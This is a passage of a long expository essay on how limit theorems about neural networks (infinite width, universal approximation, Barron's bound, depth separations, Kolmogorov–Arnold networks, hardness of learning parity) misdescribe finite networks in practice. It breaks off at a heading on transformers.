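# Asymptotic theories that misdescribed how neural networks behave in practice

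## What a limit theorem says about a finite network

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers on examples until the function can do a task such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Asymptotic theories describe how neural networks behave at some extreme, such as with infinitely many neurons, infinitely many examples, infinitely small adjustments, or perfect tuning. A limit theorem is a result of this kind, stating what holds as some quantity goes to infinity or to zero.

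Theory of this sort is about as old as machine learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that theorists first asked which functions a simple model can represent, and later asked when learning from a limited number of examples carries over to new ones. Deep networks then trained and generalized better than the classical answers could guarantee or explain. Several well-known limit theorems turned out to describe networks quite unlike the ones people train. Some arguments in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) also reason from a limiting case, such as a perfectly optimal agent or training that has run to its end.

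### Networks, training and error

The basic unit is the neuron, which is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ. A common φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its width is the number of neurons in it. A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of width N computes

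f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N φ(w_N·x + b_N)

where x is the input, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and the constant of neuron i, and aᵢ is the weight on that neuron's output. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels (784 inputs) and 1,000 hidden neurons, this already makes 786,000 adjustable numbers, which theorists loosely call "the weights". Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next, and depth is the number of layers. "Width" takes some interpreting in modern designs. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, use it for the number of channels in an image-processing layer, for instance, or for the size of the vector that runs through all the layers of a language model.

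The weights start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers that loss by repeating one update:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, so subtracting it moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. The number η is the step size, or learning rate. People usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, because using the whole data set every time takes too much computation.

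Training error is the network's error on the examples it trained on, and test error is its error on new examples from the same source. A network with 1 percent training error and 6 percent test error has a generalization gap of 5 percentage points. People who use networks care about the test error, but gradient descent optimizes only the training loss.

Theorists have studied limits of nearly every quantity in this description. They let width, depth or the number of examples go to infinity. They let the step size go to zero, which turns the jumps of gradient descent into a smooth curve called gradient flow, and they let training time go to infinity, so that the loss settles at its final value. They take these limits because nobody can follow hundreds of billions of weights one at a time, but averages over very many of them often obey simple equations.

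### Convergence, rate and constant

A sequence of numbers converges to a value L if, for any tolerance, there is a point in the sequence after which every term is within that tolerance of L. The definition doesn't limit how late that point can come, so it could be after twelve terms or after more terms than there are atoms in the Earth.

A stronger theorem comes with a bound on the error, for example

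error ≤ C/√N

The rate is the part of the bound that depends on N. If the rate is 1/√N, quadrupling N halves the bound. The constant C multiplies the rate. Theorems often don't specify its value, and their proofs often aren't designed to keep it small.

Suppose the error in question is an error rate, which cannot exceed 1 (100 percent), and suppose that C = 1,000,000.

| N | Bound with C = 1 | Bound with C = 1,000,000 |
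|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1% | 1,000,000% |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | about 3,200% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 100% |
| 10 quadrillion | 0.000001% | 1% |

Both columns are true theorems with the same limit and the same rate. But until N passes a trillion, the right-hand one allows error rates of 100 percent or more, so it rules out no classifier. No one builds layers anywhere near a trillion units wide, but language models now train on trillions of words or word fragments. The same constant can therefore make a theorem useless in practice when N is the width of a layer, but cause only a minor problem when N is the amount of training text.

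The constant can also reverse a comparison between two methods. A method with the bound 1,000,000/√N has a better rate than one with the bound 10/N^(1/4), so its guarantee is better in the limit, but it is worse for every N below 10²⁰.

The actual error may still be small. An upper bound of 3,200 percent is compatible with an actual error of 2 percent, so the theorem doesn't show whether the error is large or small.

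### Le Cam's remark

Statisticians had this argument long before deep learning. Lucien Le Cam, one of the main developers of large-sample theory, wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". He said they can suggest methods worth trying, but one must then test how well those methods do on the actual problem. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT or Sample Size*, quotes the passage and gives an example. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to estimate an unknown quantity, chooses the value that makes the observed data most probable. Every limit theorem about maximum likelihood also holds for an estimator that answers 42 whenever there are fewer than ten billion observations and uses maximum likelihood otherwise.

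Nobody proposes estimators like that, but the example shows that convergence puts no constraint on any finite initial stretch of a sequence, and every real data set and network lies in such a stretch.

Le Cam knew this and took limits anyway. He had tried to phrase his results as approximations with explicit error bounds, but reported that the bounds he could get were too often too crude and cumbersome to be useful. Geyer calls asymptotics "only a heuristic", but says that it often works and recommends checking it by simulation. In one of his examples, a model of how a trait runs in families, the large-sample formula for a confidence interval needed a correction for bias when the data covered 500 individuals. With 2,000 individuals, the bias had gone and simulation could not improve on the formula. The limit theorem is the same in both cases, so it took simulation to find that the correction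 became unnecessary somewhere between 500 and 2,000 individuals.

Researchers can check a limit theorem against neural networks by training them at several sizes and measuring whether the quantity in the theorem approaches its predicted value.

### The staircase and the diagonal

A sequence of objects can converge while the property of interest never gets closer to its value for the limiting object, which is a more serious problem than slow convergence.

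Draw a staircase from one corner of a unit square to the opposite corner, with n equal steps. Each step goes 1/n across and 1/n up, so the total length is

n × (1/n + 1/n) = 2

whatever n is. As n grows the staircase hugs the diagonal ever more tightly. Its farthest corner is 1/(n√2) away, which for a thousand steps is 0.0007, and on paper one could not tell the two apart. Yet the diagonal has length √2, about 1.414. Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, tell the story as a carpet purchase: someone has a staircase with very many steps, models it as a straight slope because "very many" is nearly infinite, and comes home with too little carpet. The buyer is 29 percent short, and a staircase with more steps would not have helped.

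The staircases converge to the diagonal, but their lengths don't approach its length, because length depends on direction and every piece of every staircase runs either flat or straight up, never at 45 degrees. Area doesn't depend on direction in this way. If the steps lie above the diagonal, the area under a staircase with n steps is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which approaches 1/2, the area under the diagonal. The straight line is therefore a safe model for estimating the area under a staircase with many steps.

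In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science Norton (2012) draws a general distinction between two ways of taking a limit. One can compute a property for each finite system and take the limit of those values, or take the limit of the systems themselves and compute the property for the limiting system. For the length of the staircase, the first method gives 2 and the second gives √2.

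Norton's own examples concern the ratio of surface area to volume in solids. If we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and keep lengthening it, the ratio approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. If we stretch the ball into an ever longer ellipsoid, the limiting shape is again the infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. If we instead enlarge the ball evenly, its ratio at radius r is 3/r, which approaches zero, but there is no limiting object, because an infinitely large sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and space has no such points.

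He uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the real system, and "idealization" for a second, usually fictitious system that stands in for it. The figure 3π/4 is an excellent approximation for long ellipsoids, but the infinite cylinder is a bad idealization of them, at least for this ratio. Papers on infinitely wide networks often study the infinite network itself, which makes it an idealization. Its properties carry over to wide finite networks only where someone has shown that the two limits agree for the property in question. Proving that the outputs agree doesn't prove that the hidden layers do.

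### A limit that works

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to its amount n through a constant R. Physicists derive it for a fictitious gas of very many molecules that do not interact. Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, uses it as his example of an idealization that works as one would hope. Real dilute gases at ordinary temperatures and pressures follow the law closely.

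Part of the reason is that a gas has far more molecules than a layer has neurons. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so random fluctuations of order 1/√N are less than one part in ten billion, and they would stay small even if multiplied by a large constant. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, 1/√N is 1.6 percent before multiplying by any constant.

The ideal gas law also becomes less accurate at high pressure and density, where molecules crowd and attract one another. Compressing a litre of gas into a thimble increases the error without changing the number of molecules, N. The law's assumption that molecules don't interact is a separate idealization with its own conditions, and increasing N does not correct the error it causes.

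A limit is even more useful when it comes with a formula for its error. Nguyen and Frigg model a skier on a slope at angle θ, first without friction and then with friction coefficient μ. Their frictionless formula overstates the distance covered after time t by ½gt²μcosθ, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a slope of 35 degrees, μ = 0.05 and three seconds, that is 1.8 metres out of 25. The frictionless skier is as unreal as a network of infinite width, but here anyone can calculate the error in a given case, provided that friction is the only thing the model left out.

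### Four questions about any limit theorem

What separates the gas law from the carpet purchase is a handful of facts that one can look up or measure.

1. Is the theorem about what exists, or about what training produces? "Some network of this type has a small error" is a statement about a set of possible weights. Gradient descent starts from one random point and follows one path, and the good network may lie nowhere near it.

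2. How large must the finite system be, constants included? A rate alone does not answer this, and a bare statement of convergence doesn't begin to.

3. Does the conclusion survive another way, or another order, of taking the limit? A network of width 1,000 with 50,000 training examples belongs to a sequence in which width grows and the data stay fixed. It belongs equally to one in which both grow in proportion, and nothing in the network picks out either sequence as the right one. (Geyer asks how a data set on the school districts of Minnesota is supposed to go to infinity, and suggests the invasion of neighbouring states, followed by rocket ships.) Order can matter as well. The fraction m/(m + n) goes to 1 if m goes to infinity first and to 0 if n does, and some limits of real networks fail to commute in just this way.

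4. Does practice move toward this limit as it scales? Engineers make networks larger by their own rules for initial weights and learning rates, and a theorem that assumes other rules may describe a place where nobody is heading. This is open to measurement. Atanasov and colleagues trained image and language networks at a range of widths and found that under one set of scaling rules the networks came close to their infinite-width behaviour at realistic sizes, in contrast to networks under another common set. The wider belief that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones has a name, the Discretization Hypothesis, which Simon and colleagues gave it while conceding that nobody has yet made it precise, let alone proved it. They do say what would refute it: a general benefit of finite size that one could not get in any other way.

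## Universal approximation and the number of neurons it needs

The best-known limit theorems about neural networks concern what a network can represent. They answered a criticism from 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks without a hidden layer cannot represent some simple functions. The textbook example is exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can only separate inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two hidden neurons are enough. With the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z), the expression φ(x + y) − 2φ(x + y − 1) gives the right answer in all four cases.

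By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well in applications. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether this success reflected a general capability or a lucky choice of problems. The capability they considered was universal approximation, which means that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network of a given type comes as close to it as desired.

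### Three theorems

The theorems concern networks with one hidden layer. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took φ to be continuous and sigmoidal, which means that φ(t) goes to 1 as t goes to infinity and to 0 as t goes to minus infinity. For any such φ he proved:

For every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]^d and every ε > 0, there exist a width N and weights such that the network's output is within ε of f(x) for every x in the cube.

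In the theorem, the function and the tolerance are fixed before the width N is chosen, so N can depend on both. Cybenko put no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights. It would be a stronger claim that one width works for every function, and that claim is false for the activation functions φ that people use. For example, on a single input, 100 ReLU neurons produce at most 101 straight pieces, which cannot follow a curve that rises and falls 10,000 times.

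Hornik and colleagues allowed φ to have jumps, as long as it never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. They proved the same statement for every such φ, every number of inputs, and every closed and bounded region. They also proved a result that covers discontinuous targets. Given any probability distribution over inputs, any measurable function f (practically anything one could write down), and any ε > 0, some network differs from f by more than ε with probability less than ε.

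Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, apart from mild technical requirements, networks built from φ can approximate every continuous function on every closed and bounded region if and only if φ is not a polynomial. The "only if" part is easy to see. If φ is a polynomial of degree 3, every network built from it is a polynomial of degree at most 3, however wide it is.

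They also remark that one can design a continuous φ so intricate that a single neuron is enough to approximate any target function of one input. Such a φ already contains the detail of every possible target, so the number of neurons means little unless φ is simple.

### Bumps and polynomials

A sigmoidal neuron with a very large weight is nearly a step, with an output of about 0 on one side of a threshold and about 1 on the other. A step at 0.2 minus a step at 0.3 gives a bump of height 1 between the two, and the output weights can rescale it. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) draws a sine curve as a row of these bumps with different heights.

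A bump is harder to build with two inputs, because each neuron's step extends along a whole line. Two steps in each direction make two crossing strips. Their sum is 2 on the square where they cross, 1 on the rest of the strips and 0 everywhere else. A neuron in a second hidden layer that switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5 is therefore active only on the square. For d inputs, the same construction takes 2d neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

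Cybenko's proof for a single hidden layer has no such construction in it. He supposes that some function is out of reach and derives a contradiction. The proof by Leshno and colleagues is more explicit, at least for smooth φ. The expression

[φ((w + h)x + b) − φ(wx + b)] / h

is a network of two neurons with almost identical weights. As h shrinks it approaches xφ′(wx + b), and with w = 0 that is simply a multiple of x. Three neurons yield x² in the same way, four yield x³, and so on, so networks can imitate any polynomial. Karl Weierstrass had proved in 1885 that polynomials approximate every continuous function on an interval. The price is in the output weights, which for x³ are of order 1/h³. At h = 0.001 that is a billion, and the approximation then depends on enormous numbers cancelling almost exactly.

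### Counting for a small photograph

A function is Lipschitz if its output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. For simplicity, we assume that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. With one input between 0 and 1, ten ReLU neurons can approximate such a function to within 0.1 by joining eleven points on its curve with straight lines. Yarotsky (2016) gives this construction in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*.

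With more inputs, the points have to fill a grid. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) calculate that a spacing of 0.01 takes 100 points in one dimension and 10¹⁰ in five. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so d = 3,072. For an accuracy of 0.1, one can cut each axis into five intervals and put one bump on each cell of the grid. This uses 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, bumps, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

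No cleverer design avoids this for general Lipschitz functions. Cutting each axis into four intervals gives 4³⁰⁷² cells, and each cell can hold a small tent of height 0.125 that points either up or down. Every pattern of up and down tents is a Lipschitz function of the permitted kind. Any two patterns differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell, so no single network can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2^(4³⁰⁷²) patterns, but a network with W weights of 32 bits each has only 2^(32W) possible settings, so W must be at least 4³⁰⁷²/32, or about 10¹⁸⁴⁸. The argument doesn't depend on neurons, so it also holds for polynomials and every other method of storing a function.

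Yarotsky's rates show how smoothness helps. For functions with n bounded derivatives he constructs a ReLU network with at most

c ε^(−d/n) (ln(1/ε) + 1)

weights, whose depth grows only as ln(1/ε). Conversely, a single architecture that serves all these functions needs at least about ε^(−d/(2n)) weights, even if each weight has unlimited precision. Very deep networks can reach that smaller exponent. The construction in *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) does so up to logarithms, and *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) traces the gain to a technique for extracting many bits from each weight. The dimension is still in the exponent. To bring d/n down to 2 for the small photograph, the function would need 1,536 bounded derivatives.

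The constant c also depends on d, and in Yarotsky's proof it is far larger than the rate. With n = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor ε^(−d) is 10³⁰⁷². The proof uses a grid with 2^d · 2d/ε intervals along each axis, so the number of cells has about 2.9 million digits.

Networks with a few million weights classify photographs well. The functions people want must therefore be very unlike typical Lipschitz functions, and the useful theory is about which functions need few neurons. Cybenko ended his paper with this question. He suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", and asked which properties of a function keep the number down.

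### Barron's class

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, gave one answer. Write the function f as a sum of waves, multiply the strength of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results:

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

where f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. If C is finite, then for every N some network with N sigmoidal neurons has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/N on a ball of radius r. The dimension does not appear in the rate.

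The reason is that a function with finite C is an average over an infinite population of neurons, and the average of a random sample of N of them has a squared error that falls as 1/N. Similarly, the error of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. This guarantees a small error on average over inputs, which is weaker than the accuracy at every input in the previous count.

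Barron also compared networks with methods that fix their building blocks in advance, such as polynomials up to a given degree, and adjust only the coefficients. With N fixed building blocks, the worst squared error in his class cannot fall faster than (1/N)^(2/d). At d = 3,072, halving that bound takes 2¹⁵³⁶ times as many terms. Networks therefore have a real advantage over polynomials, but sine waves with adjustable frequencies also achieve the 1/N rate. Barron wrote that he studied sigmoidal functions because people used them.

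The number of neurons can still depend on the dimension through C. The cube of all 32 by 32 colour images fits in a ball of radius 27.7, so the bound guarantees a mean squared error of 0.01 with 307,200 × C² neurons.

| C | Neurons sufficient for a squared error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 307,200 |
| √d, about 55 | about 940 million |
| 1.01^d, about 2 × 10¹³ | about 10³² |

Barron himself warned that C is often exponentially large in d, although he listed many functions for which it grows only like √d or d. Ordinary smoothness conditions guarantee only that C is finite. Nobody can compute C for the function that determines whether a photograph shows a cat without already having that function. The theorem explains how a high-dimensional problem could be easy for a network, but it doesn't establish whether classifying photographs is such a problem.

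### Depth

The other repair adds layers. Yarotsky uses a construction from Matus Telgarsky's 2015 work. Three ReLU neurons make a tooth g, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Feeding g into itself doubles the number of teeth, because the inner g covers the whole interval twice, once rising and once falling, and the outer g makes a tooth each time. With twenty layers, 60 neurons produce 524,288 teeth, or 2²⁰ straight pieces. With one hidden layer, each ReLU neuron adds at most one kink, so the same zigzag takes more than a million neurons. Allowing an error of just under one half doesn't reduce that number, since the approximation still has to go up and down with every tooth.

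Yarotsky uses zigzags to approximate a more common function, x². Subtracting ten increasingly fine zigzags, each a quarter as high as the one before, from the line y = x gives x² to within 0.00000024. This takes about 30 neurons in ten layers, compared with more than 700 in a single hidden layer. The same method can approximate products, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and therefore polynomials.

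In this example the gap grows with the accuracy or the number of teeth. In 2016 Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved that a gap can also grow with the number of inputs, d. Their function depends only on the length of the input vector. Two hidden layers can represent it with a moderate number of neurons, because the first can add up the squares of the inputs and the second can act on the sum. With one hidden layer, the width has to grow exponentially with d, even for a fixed, crude accuracy.

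Another measure is the number of flat pieces into which a ReLU network can divide its input space. *The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) restates a lower bound by Guido Montúfar. For two inputs and five hidden layers of eight neurons each, the bound guarantees that some choice of weights makes at least 2.4 million pieces, while forty neurons in one layer make at most 821. Berzal concludes that depth is fundamentally more powerful than width. That is true for the best choice of weights, but the count doesn't show that a useful function needs millions of pieces. Depth also doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality for general functions, since both the counting argument and Yarotsky's ε^(−d/(2n)) bound hold at any depth.

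### What universality settles

The theorems do refute the claim that networks with hidden layers can represent only a narrow class of functions. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in an application must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. That is correct, but "too few" could mean fewer than 10¹⁸⁴⁸, so the list rules out less than it seems to.

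"Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators" claimed that its theorem established that the successes of neural networks were no fluke but a reflection of universal approximation. This doesn't follow, because polynomials are also universal approximators, as are sums of sines and cosines, as Cybenko noted. If universality produced the successes, those methods should have had them too. Nor can it explain why transformers, the architecture behind current language models, displaced earlier designs. Halverson cites a proof that transformers are also universal, in their case for sequences. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

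People still cite the theorem in arguments about machine intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes opponents who reason that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only existence, that it covers fixed functions on bounded regions, and that it presupposes a stable function to approximate. These are fair restrictions on what one can infer from the theorem, but they do not support their thesis that general machine intelligence is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith also concede too much when they grant that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, because the theorem shows this only for networks of unlimited size.

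### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An older theorem, which Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s, shows that every continuous function of d inputs on the cube can be written exactly as a sum of 2d + 1 terms. Each term applies a one-variable function to a sum of one-variable functions, one for each input. For the small photograph, that means 6,145 outer functions and about 19 million inner ones, which looks manageable.

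The exponential complexity is now in the curves. The counting argument with the tents still applies, so for some Lipschitz functions the curves must hold more than 10¹⁸⁴⁹ bits in total, or about 10¹⁸⁴² each. They have to be as intricate as the φ that makes one neuron enough. Hornik and colleagues had already objected to citing Kolmogorov's theorem in support of neural networks. They wrote that the theorem needs different, unknown curves for each target and so "cannot explain the successes achieved in applications".

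In 2024 Ziming Liu and colleagues nevertheless based a new architecture, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), on the theorem. An ordinary network learns the weights on its connections and applies a fixed function φ at each neuron. A KAN learns a curve on each connection, and its neurons only add their inputs. Each curve has a modest number of adjustable coefficients, so the exact theorem doesn't cover KANs, and their designers stack more layers than the theorem uses. Halverson values KANs because people can often read the learned curves as formulas.

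*A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) introduces ordinary networks by citing universal approximation and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) by citing Kolmogorov's theorem. Since both designs have a theorem behind them, only measurements can show which works better, and recent ones could be better controlled. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports a squared error of 15 for a KAN that learned to cube numbers, against 2,600 for an ordinary network that used over a hundred times as much arithmetic. But cubing has only one input, so a single learned curve can solve it, and the result is weak evidence about problems with thousands of inputs.

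*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) tests KANs on language, which is a harder task. It warns that matching the number of weights does not make a comparison fair, and that its own runs did not equalize computation. It estimates 2.36 million operations per word fragment for an ordinary layer and 2.38 million for one KAN variant. Despite nearly equal arithmetic, KAN variants ran several times slower because their curves lack the optimized code that ordinary layers have. Better software may close that gap.

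## Functions a network can represent but training does not find

Saying that a network "can" do a task may mean that suitable weights exist, that some algorithm can find such weights from examples in a reasonable time, or that gradient descent finds them from the random initialization used in practice. Universal approximation concerns only the first claim, which doesn't imply the second. The second claim doesn't imply the third either.

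### Training three neurons

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) concerns a network with n binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights reproduce every example in a given list is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

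Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide some items into two groups so that none of several listed sets falls entirely into one group. Each item becomes a negative example, with a single 1 in that item's place. Each listed set becomes a positive example, with a 1 for every member, and the all-zero input is positive too. A hidden neuron can cut off some of the negative examples with a flat plane, and the items it cuts off form one group. If it cut off every member of a listed set, it would also cut off their sum, which is the positive example for that set. Weights that fit the examples therefore solve the puzzle. (Six extra examples rule out other ways for the output neuron to combine the two planes.)

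DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, extended the result to three neurons with a continuous φ. They also observed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst training set of each size. The proof constructs such sets from set-splitting puzzles, and photographs don't arise that way. The result also applies to a network fixed in advance. Blum and Rivest pointed out that another network or another encoding of the inputs might make the same examples easy. For instance, training is also NP-complete for a variant whose output neuron computes exclusive-or, but a single neuron that receives the inputs and the products of all pairs of inputs can fit the same examples, and standard methods find its weights quickly. So the theorem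 does not rule out that training is easy on natural data, or with more neurons than the task needs.

### Parity

Parity is more informative, because gradient descent fails even though a fast algorithm exists. The target depends on a secret subset of d input bits. It is +1 if the number of ones in the subset is even and −1 if it is odd.

A small network computes this. If s is the number of ones among k chosen bits, then

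1 − 2φ(s) + 4φ(s − 1) − 4φ(s − 2) + …

with k ReLU neurons zigzags between 1 and −1 at the whole numbers. Thirty bits need thirty neurons.

Finding the subset is also easy. Each example gives a linear equation, because it shows whether a sum of unknown zeros and ones is even or odd. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, can solve these equations. With 30 bits, a few more than 30 random examples are nearly always enough, and solving takes on the order of 30³, or 27,000, steps.

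In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons to compute parities of d bits. Such a network can represent every one of these parities, but learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

They trace the failure to the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target, and half the squared error the loss. The gradient is then the average over all inputs of

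(p(x) − h(x)) ∇p(x)

so the target matters only through the average of h(x)∇p(x), its correlation with ∇p. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes their correlation zero. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions: the squared correlations of any one function with all 2^d parities add up to at most that function's mean square. If G² bounds the mean square of ∇p, the average parity gets at most a 2^d-th part of it:

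Var(gradient) ≤ G²/2^d

The variance is over the choice of subset, so it measures how much the gradient depends on the target function. For other families of uncorrelated functions, the number of functions in the family replaces 2^d.

| Bits | Possible subsets | Typical dependence of the gradient on the subset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | at most 3% of G |
| 20 | about 1 million | at most 0.1% of G |
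| 30 | about 1.07 billion | at most 0.003% of G |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | at most 0.0000001% of G |

An average over m random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√m. At 30 bits, a single step would therefore need about a billion examples to distinguish the signal from the noise, and there are only about a billion possible inputs. The bound holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it makes G enormous. The difficulty does depend on the subset being secret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time, can solve the parity of all the bits.

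### Averages and single examples

The variance bound describes the gradient at one setting of the weights, but training takes many steps. To analyze whole runs, theorists use statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm has no access to individual examples. Instead, it queries the average of some function over the data and receives an answer that may be off by a given tolerance. Gradient descent fits this description because each step averages derivatives over a batch of examples, as Song, Vempala and colleagues explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017).

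If the tolerance is 0.01, the same argument about perpendicular directions shows that at most 1/0.01², or 10,000, parities can shift a given average by more than the tolerance. If every answer is the one random labels would give, each question rules out at most 10,000 parities. Ruling out all the parities of 30 bits then takes more than 100,000 questions, and for 100 bits it takes about 10²⁶. This calculation assumes the least helpful answers the tolerance allows, and real sampling noise may not be that unhelpful.

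Song and colleagues proved a similar bound for smoother targets and better-behaved inputs. Their inputs can follow a bell curve, and their target is a wave-like function of the sum of a secret subset of the n inputs. Although a network with one hidden layer of roughly √n neurons can compute this function, statistical-query algorithms need a number of queries that grows exponentially with n to learn it. In experiments, trained networks predicted no better than a constant function once the waves were sharp enough or n was large enough.

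All of this depends on averaging gradients over examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) calls the small variance a strong intuition but not a proof, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual examples. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) then proved that stochastic gradient descent can do this when it uses one example per step. For any learning problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, they construct a network of polynomial size, and starting weights for it, from which stochastic gradient descent reaches practically the same accuracy. The starting weights don't depend on which function the network has to learn.

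The starting network is in effect a computer. Its weights encode a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, and the gradient updates write the examples into its memory. Welper (2020) built another such network in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, where the steps of gradient descent follow those of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. No gradient passes through the part of the network that is supposed to do the task. Welper describes the construction as "not intended for practical computations".

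These theorems predict little about ordinary training because it starts from random weights, which have almost no chance of encoding Gaussian elimination. Universality of gradient descent means that good initial weights exist, much as universal approximation means that good final weights exist. Anyone who could write down those initial weights would already have the learning algorithm and could run it directly. The theorems do rule out a proof that gradient descent in general cannot learn parity, so a proof of failure has to restrict the initial weights, the noise or the batch size.

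Abbe and Sandon show that, for sufficiently large n, gradient descent cannot learn parities of n bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps if it averages over all inputs and its updates carry random noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10). At 300 bits, that excludes runs of up to a billion steps. At 30 bits, where the experiment had already failed, the formula would exclude only runs of fewer than eight steps.

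### Staircases

Parity gives no partial credit. A network that has found 29 of 30 secret bits computes a function with zero correlation to the target. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which functions do reward partial progress. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that a product of bits is a parity, and compare

z₁z₂z₃  and  z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

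where the three z's are unknown members of a long list of d inputs.

When the first-layer weights are near zero, the gradient for the weight on an input is proportional to that input's correlation with the target. For z₁z₂z₃ every such correlation is zero, so the gradient does not distinguish the three relevant inputs from the others. The second function does correlate with z₁, so the weights on z₁ grow. Neurons that respond to z₁ then receive a gradient from the term z₁z₂, which increases their weights on z₂. Once those have grown, the term z₁z₂z₃ increases the weights on z₃ in the same way.

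Abbe and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer learns the staircase, but not the bare product, from a number of examples proportional to d. Methods with fixed features, such as kernel methods, need on the order of d³ examples for both. In general, the network learns a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ satisfies this condition, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because its last term adds two variables at once. The condition is also sufficient, except for special coefficients, such as some symmetric ones.

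This too is a limit theorem, in which d goes to infinity while the number of relevant bits stays fixed. A network that fails to learn the function from a number of examples proportional to d may still learn it from more. With 1,000 inputs there are about 166 million possible triples, and searching through them is slow but feasible. The theorem suggests that training succeeds on natural data when simple features are predictive on their own and help the network learn more complicated ones, though whether photographs or text have that structure has to be tested empirically.

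### Transformers

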